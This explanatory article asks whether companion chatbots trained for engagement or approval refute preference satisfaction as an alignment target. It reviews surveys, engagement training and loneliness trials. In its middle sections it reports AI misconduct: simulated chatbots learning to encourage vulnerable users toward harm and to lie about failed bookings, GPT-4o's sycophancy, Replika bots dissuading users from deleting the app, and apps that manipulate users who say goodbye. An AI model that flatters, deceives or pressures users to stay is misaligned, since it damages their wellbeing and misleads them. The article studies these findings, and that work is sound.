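# Companion chatbots built for engagement as a test of preference satisfaction in AI alignment

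## Why are companion chatbots used to test theories of AI alignment?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Other chatbots can become companions temporarily, as when someone opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet and ends up telling it about a divorce.

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as they should. A common idea in the field is that an AI is aligned with a person when it gives that person what they want. A companion chatbot might do this every evening for months and still leave its user lonelier or more dependent. Critics therefore use companion chatbots to test the idea and two proposals for fixing it.

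### How many people use them

Estimates for adults run from 4% to 33%, and much of the spread comes from what the surveys count. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said they ever use chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them.

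Three months later, a survey from Elon University, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), put the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Its much wider definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for purposes such as amusement, personal advice or talking over their feelings. About a fifth of that group had turned to a chatbot when they felt lonely. That is roughly 5% of adults online, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

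In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census. They found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

Young people report more use. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, and that 33% used them for social interaction and relationships, from practising conversation to romance. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reported the same share, 33%, in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

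Most of this companionship happens on general-purpose chatbots rather than companion apps. In the British sample, 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT for companionship and 5% had used a dedicated app. Among companion users in the Elon survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, 83% had used ChatGPT for any purpose in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. Dedicated apps do seem to keep people talking longer. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis in which Character.AI users spent about four times as long in their conversations as ChatGPT users. Findings about Replika may therefore not apply to ChatGPT, and a standard that fits only Replika would miss most people who use AI for companionship.

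### Three candidates for the target

Kirk and colleagues start from a standard definition of alignment, in which developers build values or principles into an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The definition leaves open what the system ought to do. An alignment target is the standard that answers this question, and it is distinct from the training method. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a chatbot's replies, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and they then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Developers could use this method for different targets by asking raters either which reply they enjoyed more or which reply a good counsellor would have given.

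A hypothetical user, Ruth, helps distinguish the targets. She has moved to a new city and joined a weekly club. She begins talking to a companion chatbot for two hours a night and feels better each time. After a while she quits the club. Six months on, she has fewer friends than when she started. The example does not specify whether the chatbot caused this or whether Ruth minds.

Preference satisfaction is the view that an AI is aligned with a user to the degree that it brings about what the user prefers. Preferences may be expressed, in a request or a rating, or revealed, meaning inferred from the user's choices. If Ruth, who uses a companion chatbot, rates their conversations highly and returns every night, the chatbot does well by both measures.

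The preference satisfaction view of alignment is easy to confuse with desire satisfaction theories in philosophy, which hold, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, that a person's life goes well when they get what they want. Desire satisfaction theories are about what is good for Ruth, while the alignment view is about what a machine should do for her, and a person can hold either without the other.

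The idealized-preference target grew out of a problem in the theory of wellbeing. If you want cherry pie and don't know that you are allergic to cherries, eating it satisfies your desire but does you no good. *AI Wellbeing* describes one solution, which is to count only what an idealized version of you, who knew the relevant facts, would advise you to want. In alignment, the target becomes what Ruth would want for herself if she were fully informed, reasoning well and free of distorting influence. A related but more modest target is reflective endorsement, which is Ruth's own approval of her nightly habit after she has considered it with relevant information. Ruth can actually do this, whereas the idealized Ruth is hypothetical and someone has to work out what she would say.

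A relational target is instead a standard for the quality of an AI's relationship with its user and for its effect on the user's other relationships. One version comes from care ethics, a feminist tradition in moral philosophy that starts from dependence, needs and responsibilities within relationships. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) applies care ethics to chatbots that people use to cope with emotions. It covers whether a conversation made someone feel better, but also their connections to others, their patterns of dependency and their ability to cope and find support. The other version uses role-based norms, which are the standards attached to a social role such as friend, nurse or assistant. Under either version, the dropped club is relevant before anyone asks what an idealized Ruth would have preferred.

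"Relational" also has a second meaning in this literature, which can cause confusion. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) develop a relational account of whether AI systems themselves deserve moral consideration. A relational target, as defined here, implies nothing about the chatbot's moral standing. They also propose assessing companion products for their relational impact, which is closer to the present subject.

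### What preferentism commits you to

The fullest statement of the view under test comes from its critics. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, take the word "preferentist" from the philosophy of welfare and attach it to four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
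- Rational agency consists in maximizing expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI aligned with one person should act so as to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI aligned with several people should maximize the satisfaction of their aggregated preferences.

They call this a cluster of views, not a single theory, and they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four. They call the thesis about a single person preference matching, and this is the one that companion chatbots challenge, since aggregation hardly arises for a chatbot with one user. Developers can apply preference matching in practice largely because the claim about behaviour lets them infer what people want from what they do.

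The usual formula for doing so makes the probability of a choice *c* proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here β measures how consistently a person picks the option that is best by their own values. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. Suppose Ruth stays in with the chatbot on nine of ten club nights. Odds of nine to one imply that the chatbot's expected utility exceeds the club's by ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 when β is 1. The calculation gives the same answer whether she stayed in because she loves the conversations, because she was tired, or because she finds it hard to stop. The formula allows for random error but has no term for a systematic tendency to make choices Ruth would regret. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to revealed preferences in *Full-Stack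 Alignment*. They argue that revealed preferences combine a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction and offer no way to separate them.

Preference matching has other problems. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, its usual form treats a person's preferences as static, complete, independent of context and independent of other people. Ruth's are probably none of these. Half a year with a partner that seldom disagrees could change what she looks for in company. She may have no settled preference between an easy evening and a friendship that takes time to build. What she wants at eleven at night may differ from what she wants when a colleague invites her out, and some of what she wants depends on what her friends want from her.

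They accept preference matching for some tasks. When buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, people usually know how to weigh cost against quality or time against comfort, and a system that learns those weights and stays within the task can do little damage. A companion chatbot is very different because people use it for months, it affects most parts of their lives, and it involves values that they do not normally trade at a fixed rate.

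They propose a role-based standard, in which a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, who recognizes among other things that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. They argue that much existing training already works this way, since raters typically judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not what they would want as users. They regard informed preferences as a partial solution. For example, they think it doesn't resolve the problem of adaptive preferences, which people form under pressure or when their options are poor. Satisfying such preferences may not serve the person.

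### The argument from companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are largely meant to affect how users feel, so user satisfaction is a tempting measure of their success. Many other AI products can be checked independently, for example by running code or comparing a translation with its source. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) point out that comfort and company show up immediately in ratings and engagement, while effects on users' human relationships build up slowly and are much harder to detect in training. They call relying on the quick signal alignment myopia. *Positive Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of preference-based training in general, noting that users may prefer flattery to truth, or more conversation to more insight.

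A relationship with a chatbot also changes what a user wants and how they rate what they get. Conventional alignment research, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, assumes that human goals are fixed in advance and come from outside the interaction. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI's social cues shape a user's preferences in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. This can happen without the system or the user intending it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard that counts only satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by changing what they want.

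Put together, these points yield an argument in four steps.

1. A companion chatbot gives its users what they want.
2. Some of those users are worse off as a result.
3. So satisfying people's wants is not enough for alignment.
4. A relational target explains why better than an idealized-preference target does.

Researchers can test whether users get what they want once they have defined "want". In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI, which supports the claim that users get what they want if "want" refers to the preferences they express. But psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again, and the two diverged over four weeks in the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues. If people keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less, it satisfies their preferences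 only in the sense of wanting.

The claim of harm is also empirical and causal, which makes it hard to establish. The Gallup survey that Gault reported found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but did not establish which came first. The claim also depends on which harm is meant. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking connection and isolation is having few social contacts, so Ruth could be more isolated than before without feeling lonely. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional regulation in a way that is hard to give up or that displaces other support. Calling Ruth "worse off" involves a value judgement as well, so if she is content with fewer friends, anyone making the claim has to explain why that is a loss.

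Inferring misalignment from harm requires a philosophical premise that the four steps leave out, which is that an AI aligned with someone does not make that person worse off by serving their wants. A preferentist can reject this premise. A taxi driver who takes you to the casino you asked for has done the job, and perhaps an aligned AI is one that does the job. This reply is consistent, but it undermines the reason for aligning AI with preferences, which according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues was to make AI safe and keep it in line with people's values. A preferentist who gives this reply can no longer promise that result.

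A better reply is that the developers measured the wrong thing. Perhaps Ruth wanted friends all along, and minutes of conversation were a bad proxy for that. Many companion products may not even be designed to satisfy their users' preferences. Engagement optimization means training or designing a system to increase measured use. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection turns into engagement metrics, then daily active users, then quarterly revenue. Harm from such a product might be evidence against the business but not against the theory. Denton and colleagues say that current alignment methods are not the only cause of the risks they list. The test is fair only if the chatbot does what some version of preference satisfaction would recommend. That is plausible for versions that rely on ratings and repeat visits, but much less so for the idealized version.

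The comparison between the two repairs is also mostly philosophical. Both might imply that something went wrong in Ruth's case, and no survey will then show which one correctly identifies what it was. Data can show whether developers are able to build either target into a product, and whether users do better when developers try.

If the missing premise holds, one well-documented case involving companion chatbots can refute the claim that satisfying wants is enough for alignment, even if most users are fine, because the claim covers every case. The exception would not show that preferences are irrelevant to alignment, or that satisfying them fails in other uses, such as buying groceries. It would give even less support to a relational theory of AI in general. Companionship is a relationship, so a standard built around relationships is likely to do well on this example, but it may have little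 to offer for a system that schedules freight.

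## How does training for engagement or approval produce a chatbot that fosters dependence?

Ordinary training on signals that look harmless can produce a chatbot that keeps Ruth home from her club, even if the developer never wanted one. The developer records something users do, such as rating a message, answering it or coming back the next day, and uses the record to label particular replies. For example, a reply that the user answered might be labelled good, and the last one before the user left might be labelled bad. The reward model then learns to predict these labels, and its scores guide the chatbot's training as before. Some developers instead leave the chatbot unchanged and use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of several replies it has drafted.

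When the label comes from people comparing two replies, the reward model usually relies on the choice formula from the previous section, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality. For replies A and B it becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

where r is the reward model's score and β is again the consistency of people's choices. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. If people pick a flattering reply over a frank one three times out of four, the flattering reply ends up ahead by ln 3 / β, whether they found it more accurate or just nicer to hear.

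Engagement data requires a similar assumption. Many papers on recommender systems, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, presume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Much alignment research also treats a person's behaviour as an attempt to maximize a sum of rewards over time. A simple objective for a companion chatbot, built the same way, would be

J = E[r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T)]

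where s₁ to s_T are one user's sessions and r scores each of them. Suppose r is the number of hours Ruth spends talking. A chatbot that sends her off to the club once a week gets six two-hour sessions a week, or 312 hours over 26 weeks. A chatbot that persuades her to stay in gets 364. The second wins by 52 hours, and the friends she might have made at the club appear nowhere in J. Losing them costs nothing, and the free evening even adds to the score. If the developer maximizes the average rating per session instead, the lost evening makes no difference either way.

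Published training methods optimize over periods much shorter than six months. Their reward models typically score one reply at a time, so the chatbot has no direct way to learn that a user with fewer friends talks more. Users' behavior over longer periods has an influence when a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that retains the most users after a month.

### The signals companies have used

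Microsoft released XiaoIce, an early companion chatbot, in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) describe tuning it to raise the expected number of conversation turns per session. They modelled chat as a series of decisions in which the system picks a skill or a reply and receives a reward from the user's response, with the goal of maximizing turns in the long run. They reported that XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, more than other chatbots and even human conversations.

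XiaoIce's designers knew that the length of a single conversation could be a misleading measure. A bland reply asking what the user means can prolong one conversation but make the user less likely to return, so they averaged conversation length over one to six months. This guards against boring users but not against dependence, because a user who can't stop raises the long-run average just as much as one who is delighted. As an example of XiaoIce's success, the designers describe a user who, after nine weeks, preferred it whenever he needed someone to talk to.

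One text conversation with XiaoIce in China lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. The developers set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to force small breaks for the sake of users' health. They also asked whether a user should stay in control if she was isolating herself by talking only to XiaoIce. So the developers had seen the problem by 2018, and they dealt with it by adding the timeout on top of the objective.

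Five years later, the company behind the companion app Chai published live tests of training for longer conversations. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from 50 million partial conversations. In their main method, a reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least a set number of further messages. They trained a reward model to predict this and used it to choose among four candidate replies each time the chatbot spoke, leaving the chatbot's own weights unchanged. The best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised the share of users active on day 30 by about 30%.

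One month-long test compared three things the reward model might predict. Changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues found that avoiding replies that users wanted to replace brought back twice as many extra users as prolonging the conversation did, although they had assumed that captivated users both talk longer and return more often. Part of the gain in retention therefore probably reflects ordinary improvement in the replies. They also found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length doesn't depend only on what the chatbot says. They did not measure whether anyone became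 lonelier or more dependent.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a related conflict among users of an older chatbot, Zo. The 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions overall. That is only a correlation, but it means "engagement" isn't one quantity, so a company has to decide which part to pursue.

More recent disclosures show that developers still measure success mainly by engagement. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) names user engagement as the main objective for a chat AI and retention as the industry standard. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests of every model update. The two primary indicators are how often users engage at all during the test period and how much those who do engage use the system.

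Training for approval can produce different behavior from training for engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which messages would receive a "Love" reaction. Developers tested the resulting chatbots on live users, with at least a million prompts per version. Giving the reward model's score a moderate weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. But the chatbot trained with the heavy weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to friendly goodbyes. An engagement metric would have penalized that habit, so the kind of distortion depends on which signal is used.

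Companies have a financial reason to care about these numbers, since companion apps typically make money from engagement, as De Freitas (2026) observes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Chai's *Strategic Round II*, a company timeline, credits the reward model it deployed in March 2023 with a huge boost in day-30 retention, and Chai (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million. A flat subscription rewards renewals rather than hours of use, because someone who talks for five hours a day pays the same as someone who talks for ten minutes and costs more to serve. Advertising and per-message charges reward the extra hours directly.

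### How approval can go wrong

In AI safety, reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learns to knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. They warn of social reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its score by influencing the user. It can change both how the user perceives a reply and what the user wants. If Ruth comes to feel that her chatbot understands her better than anyone at the club does, she may rate its next answer more highly even though the answers have not improved.

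A chatbot can foster dependence through flattery or through emotional pressure not to end the relationship. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of Replika chatbots dissuading users from deleting the app, and compare this to the classic safety worry that an AI might resist being shut down. They think such behaviour may be most worrying when nobody intended it, since users can at least recognize and guard against a scammer.

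In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a similar effect in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to play users who gave it thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. They then repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the feedback and collected new conversations. In one setting, users confessed a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot whose booking tool had failed learned to tell users that their booking had gone through.

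It seems unlikely that everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible. They described a minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and only this minority approved of harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. This behaviour wins the most approval, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the 98% and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the 2%. The result held even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

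The remedies mostly did not work well. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the manipulative chatbots from the original.

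The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers' prompts determined what those users rewarded. So it shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real users give it. The vulnerable users were dependent from the start, so the chatbot exploited their dependence rather than creating it. The finding still matters for companion apps, because such users might make up much more than 2% of their audience.

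OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 is closer to a test on real users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

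The checks before release failed. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. Testing whether users like a model is a poor check on one that has learned to please them. But OpenAI released several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up training than it first appears. It also lasted only days, too short to show anything about dependence.

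### What happens when users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye has stated a preference to stop chatting, which conflicts with maximizing a metric such as minutes of use. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) ran 200 short scripted chats on each of six companion apps, said goodbye after four exchanges and coded the app's reply.

On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the six apps used at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for wellbeing, produced none. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot claimed to need the user, demanded an answer, hinted at something it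 had not yet said or acted out grabbing the user's arm.

To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also increased both figures, but by less. A second experiment with 1,160 adults found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

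Enjoyment did not explain the extra messages. Curiosity explained those that followed the "one more thing" reply, and anger contributed to the number of messages under every tactic. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and some reassured the chatbot as they left.

These effects are small, and the experimenters told participants when to say goodbye, so few had any pressing reason to leave. Staying another minute and a half with an unfamiliar chatbot is also far from emotional dependence. The experiments show that a single line can delay someone's departure, but the researchers leave to future work whether hundreds of such lines over several months would make a person dependent.

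De Freitas has since proposed that this might happen because a chatbot that seems hurt when its user leaves appeals to the user's urge to look after others. Leaving would then mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them. The farewell experiment gives this idea little support. Guilt did not explain any of the extra engagement, and the neediest reply, in which the chatbot claimed to exist solely for the user, prolonged conversations the least. But fifteen minutes is hardly enough time to start feeling responsible for a chatbot, so a fair test would need users who are already attached to one.

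Some of these tactics would drive customers away, which might lead companies to drop them. In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 74 after the chatbot acted out restraining the user, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After "one more thing" it was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral reply. A company that tracked cancellations would therefore have a reason to remove the possessive lines and keep the "one more thing" hook, which was also the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. De Freitas (2026), summarizing the research for a talk, reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people there when they perceive manipulative intent.

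### Trained in or written in

The farewell audit can't show what caused the replies. De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether the replies result from optimizing the model, from developers' prompts or from side effects of fine-tuning, and whether designers know how common they are. The researchers wrote the replies into their experimental chatbot, so they could measure the effect of the replies but not what causes them in commercial apps.

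Some of this behaviour is clearly designed. XiaoIce's developers gave it the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl after finding that most of the users they considered desirable were young women, and its 30-minute timeout was a rule. Other behaviour emerged from training without anyone asking for it, including the lies in the booking simulation, the premature endings in the Love-reaction test, and GPT-4o's sycophancy, although OpenAI could not say how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

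Companion apps may also foster dependence for reasons other than engagement training. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's model on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland, and the model may well have learned dramatic partings from them. Chai also lets users create their own characters, so a boyfriend character may be possessive because a user wrote him that way. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed Noé Campo, who built the companion platform Seewa AI in three weeks. A product made that quickly probably relies on prompts and someone else's model, with no engagement training of its own.

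Chai has published the most detailed account of optimizing for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Its methods may have changed between 2023 and the audit, and the other companies may train harder for engagement without saying so. Still, the ranking doesn't support a simple link between engagement training and manipulative farewells.

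A company could determine whether its own chatbot learned to plead with departing users by comparing its farewells before and after training on user signals, with the persona prompt held fixed. The answer would affect the argument against preference satisfaction. If a designer wrote "please don't leave" into the prompt to increase use, the app is overriding the user's just-stated preference to leave, and the fault lies with engagement optimization. If the line emerged because users had rated similar replies highly, a method for satisfying their preferences produced it.

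## Do companion chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

There is reason to expect that chatbots trained for engagement or approval will harm users, but only studies of users can show whether they do. A single conversation can make someone feel less lonely, at least for a while. Smaller trials lasting several weeks have found little effect on loneliness in either direction. The largest trial, in France, found that daily conversations with AI about personal matters made people lonelier on average. The evidence on emotional dependence is much weaker.

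Researchers disagree partly because they compare the chatbot with different things. Talking to a chatbot may well be an improvement for Ruth if she would otherwise have spent the evening watching television, but probably not if she would have gone to her club.

### Relief after a conversation

The main evidence of a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), a series of studies later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. In one experiment, the researchers measured loneliness before and after a single session in which each participant either talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as the person did and better than the videos. It also helped more than people expected.

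Another experiment compared a warm, empathetic version of a chatbot with a competent one that showed no empathy and one that could do very little. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the empathetic version reduced loneliness most, the competent one reduced it slightly, and the limited one had no effect. The researchers concluded that the relief depended partly on how well the chatbot performed, but especially on whether it made people feel heard.

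People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a sympathetic listener can guess what the researchers hope to find. To check whether this explained the result, De Freitas and colleagues ran another experiment in which they measured loneliness only afterwards, and people who had talked to the chatbot still reported less of it than the comparison group. The relief is therefore probably real, but participants reported it within minutes of the conversation.

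The same team had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness fell, but it fell in the control group too, so the experiment is better evidence of repeated short-term relief than of a lasting change. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, writes that nearly 1,000 older adults in a New York pilot programme used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. But people often join such programmes when they feel especially lonely, and some would have felt better a few months later anyway.

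### Trials lasting several weeks

Researchers can test the effects of regular use by assigning it at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the assignment. Four trials have followed people for two to four weeks.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, compared text with voice and personal conversations with other kinds. The trial closest to a test of a companion app is by Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, who assigned people to Replika or to word games. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues compared a chatbot with a fellow student. The French trial is by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*

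| Trial | Participants | Length | Chatbot use | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Text or voice, on personal or other topics | Other chatbot users | No significant effect of the assigned condition |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 American adults | 3 weeks | Replika, at least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant effect |
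| Li and colleagues | 296 first-semester students | 2 weeks | Daily texting with a supportive chatbot | Texting a student, or a one-sentence journal | Chatbot no better than the journal; texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | At least one personal conversation a day, with any AI tool | Life as usual | Loneliness rose |

Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues used a chatbot, so the trial can only compare kinds of chatbot use. Participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, but without a group that used no chatbot, nobody can tell how much of that improvement would have happened anyway.

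Li and colleagues studied first-semester students, who have often just left their friends behind and have good reason to want company. They instructed their chatbot, Sam, to listen actively, validate emotions and show that it cared. Students who texted another student became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted Sam ended up as lonely as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

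Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam did improve students' moods straight after a conversation, which fits the earlier findings of short-term relief. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Feeling heard may therefore lift someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely after a fortnight. Li suggests in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that people also need to give support, and the students did express much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Unlike Sam, another student can also invite them to a study group.

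The comparison was not quite even, because the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. The trial suggests that a supportive chatbot is a weak substitute for a new acquaintance, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot is useless to someone who has nobody.

### The French result

Fréget and colleagues found that their chatbot group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group. People in the chatbot group also ate more dinners alone and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as enjoyable. The argument against preference satisfaction depends on cases where pleasant conversations leave people worse off, and this result is close to that pattern.

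This need not contradict the trial of Replika, because the trials differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. With its 183 people split evenly, the Replika trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. The corresponding figure in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), which Fréget, Reshef and Senik registered before their trial, was 0.06. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. So Replika could easily have had an effect as large as the one in France without Guingrich and Graziano detecting it.

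The French trial was also large enough that a small effect could be statistically significant. A tiny average increase in loneliness could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users, though any one of them might not notice it.

The French trial deserves the most weight of the four because it was large and randomized, and the researchers registered its outcomes in advance. The outcomes included a three-item loneliness scale, life satisfaction and mood, with meals eaten alone and meetings with friends as secondary measures. Since the results on all these measures were consistent, one badly worded question is unlikely to explain the finding.

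But it's less clear what caused the harm. The researchers compared AI conversations with life as usual, so the chatbot group differed both in talking to an AI and in spending part of each day on their personal problems. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, making someone a little less inclined to go out. Writing about the same problems every night might do that too. Li and colleagues used a better comparison in this respect, a journal, and their chatbot did no worse. Repeating the French trial with a third group that wrote about their problems for as long as the chatbot group talked would help show whether the AI itself caused the harm.

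Participants could also use any AI tool they liked. This makes the trial realistic, because most people who use AI for companionship use general-purpose chatbots. But the trial can't show that products trained for engagement are worse than other chatbots, or that the harm would disappear if companies stopped training for engagement.

Finally, the participants talked to AI because researchers asked them to. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce may benefit more from it than someone completing a daily task for a study. The divorced user may also be at greater risk, since they are likely to use it for longer and have fewer people around them. The trial measured the effect of asking ordinary adults to talk to AI, and that effect may differ for people who seek out a companion.

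### Why studies of existing users are hard to interpret

Studies of people who chose a chatbot for themselves avoid that problem but introduce others. Ruth started talking to hers after moving to a city where she knew almost nobody. A survey taken that month would have found a lonely woman with a chatbot, even if the chatbot made no difference to her. This is self-selection, where people who take up chatbots already differ from those who don't. A related problem is reverse causation, which can continue after someone has started. Ruth might talk to the chatbot more during a bad month because she feels lonelier.

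The same problem can arise inside a randomized trial. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation, but not the number of minutes. People who chose to use their chatbot more had worse outcomes, but people who were already struggling may have talked more. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the trial, describes the link with heavy use as a correlation. Participants also averaged only about five minutes a day, far less than Ruth's two hours, so even if those minutes caused the worse outcomes, we could infer little about her.

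*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. The researchers measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. So people may form something like a relationship with a chatbot they think they use for entertainment.

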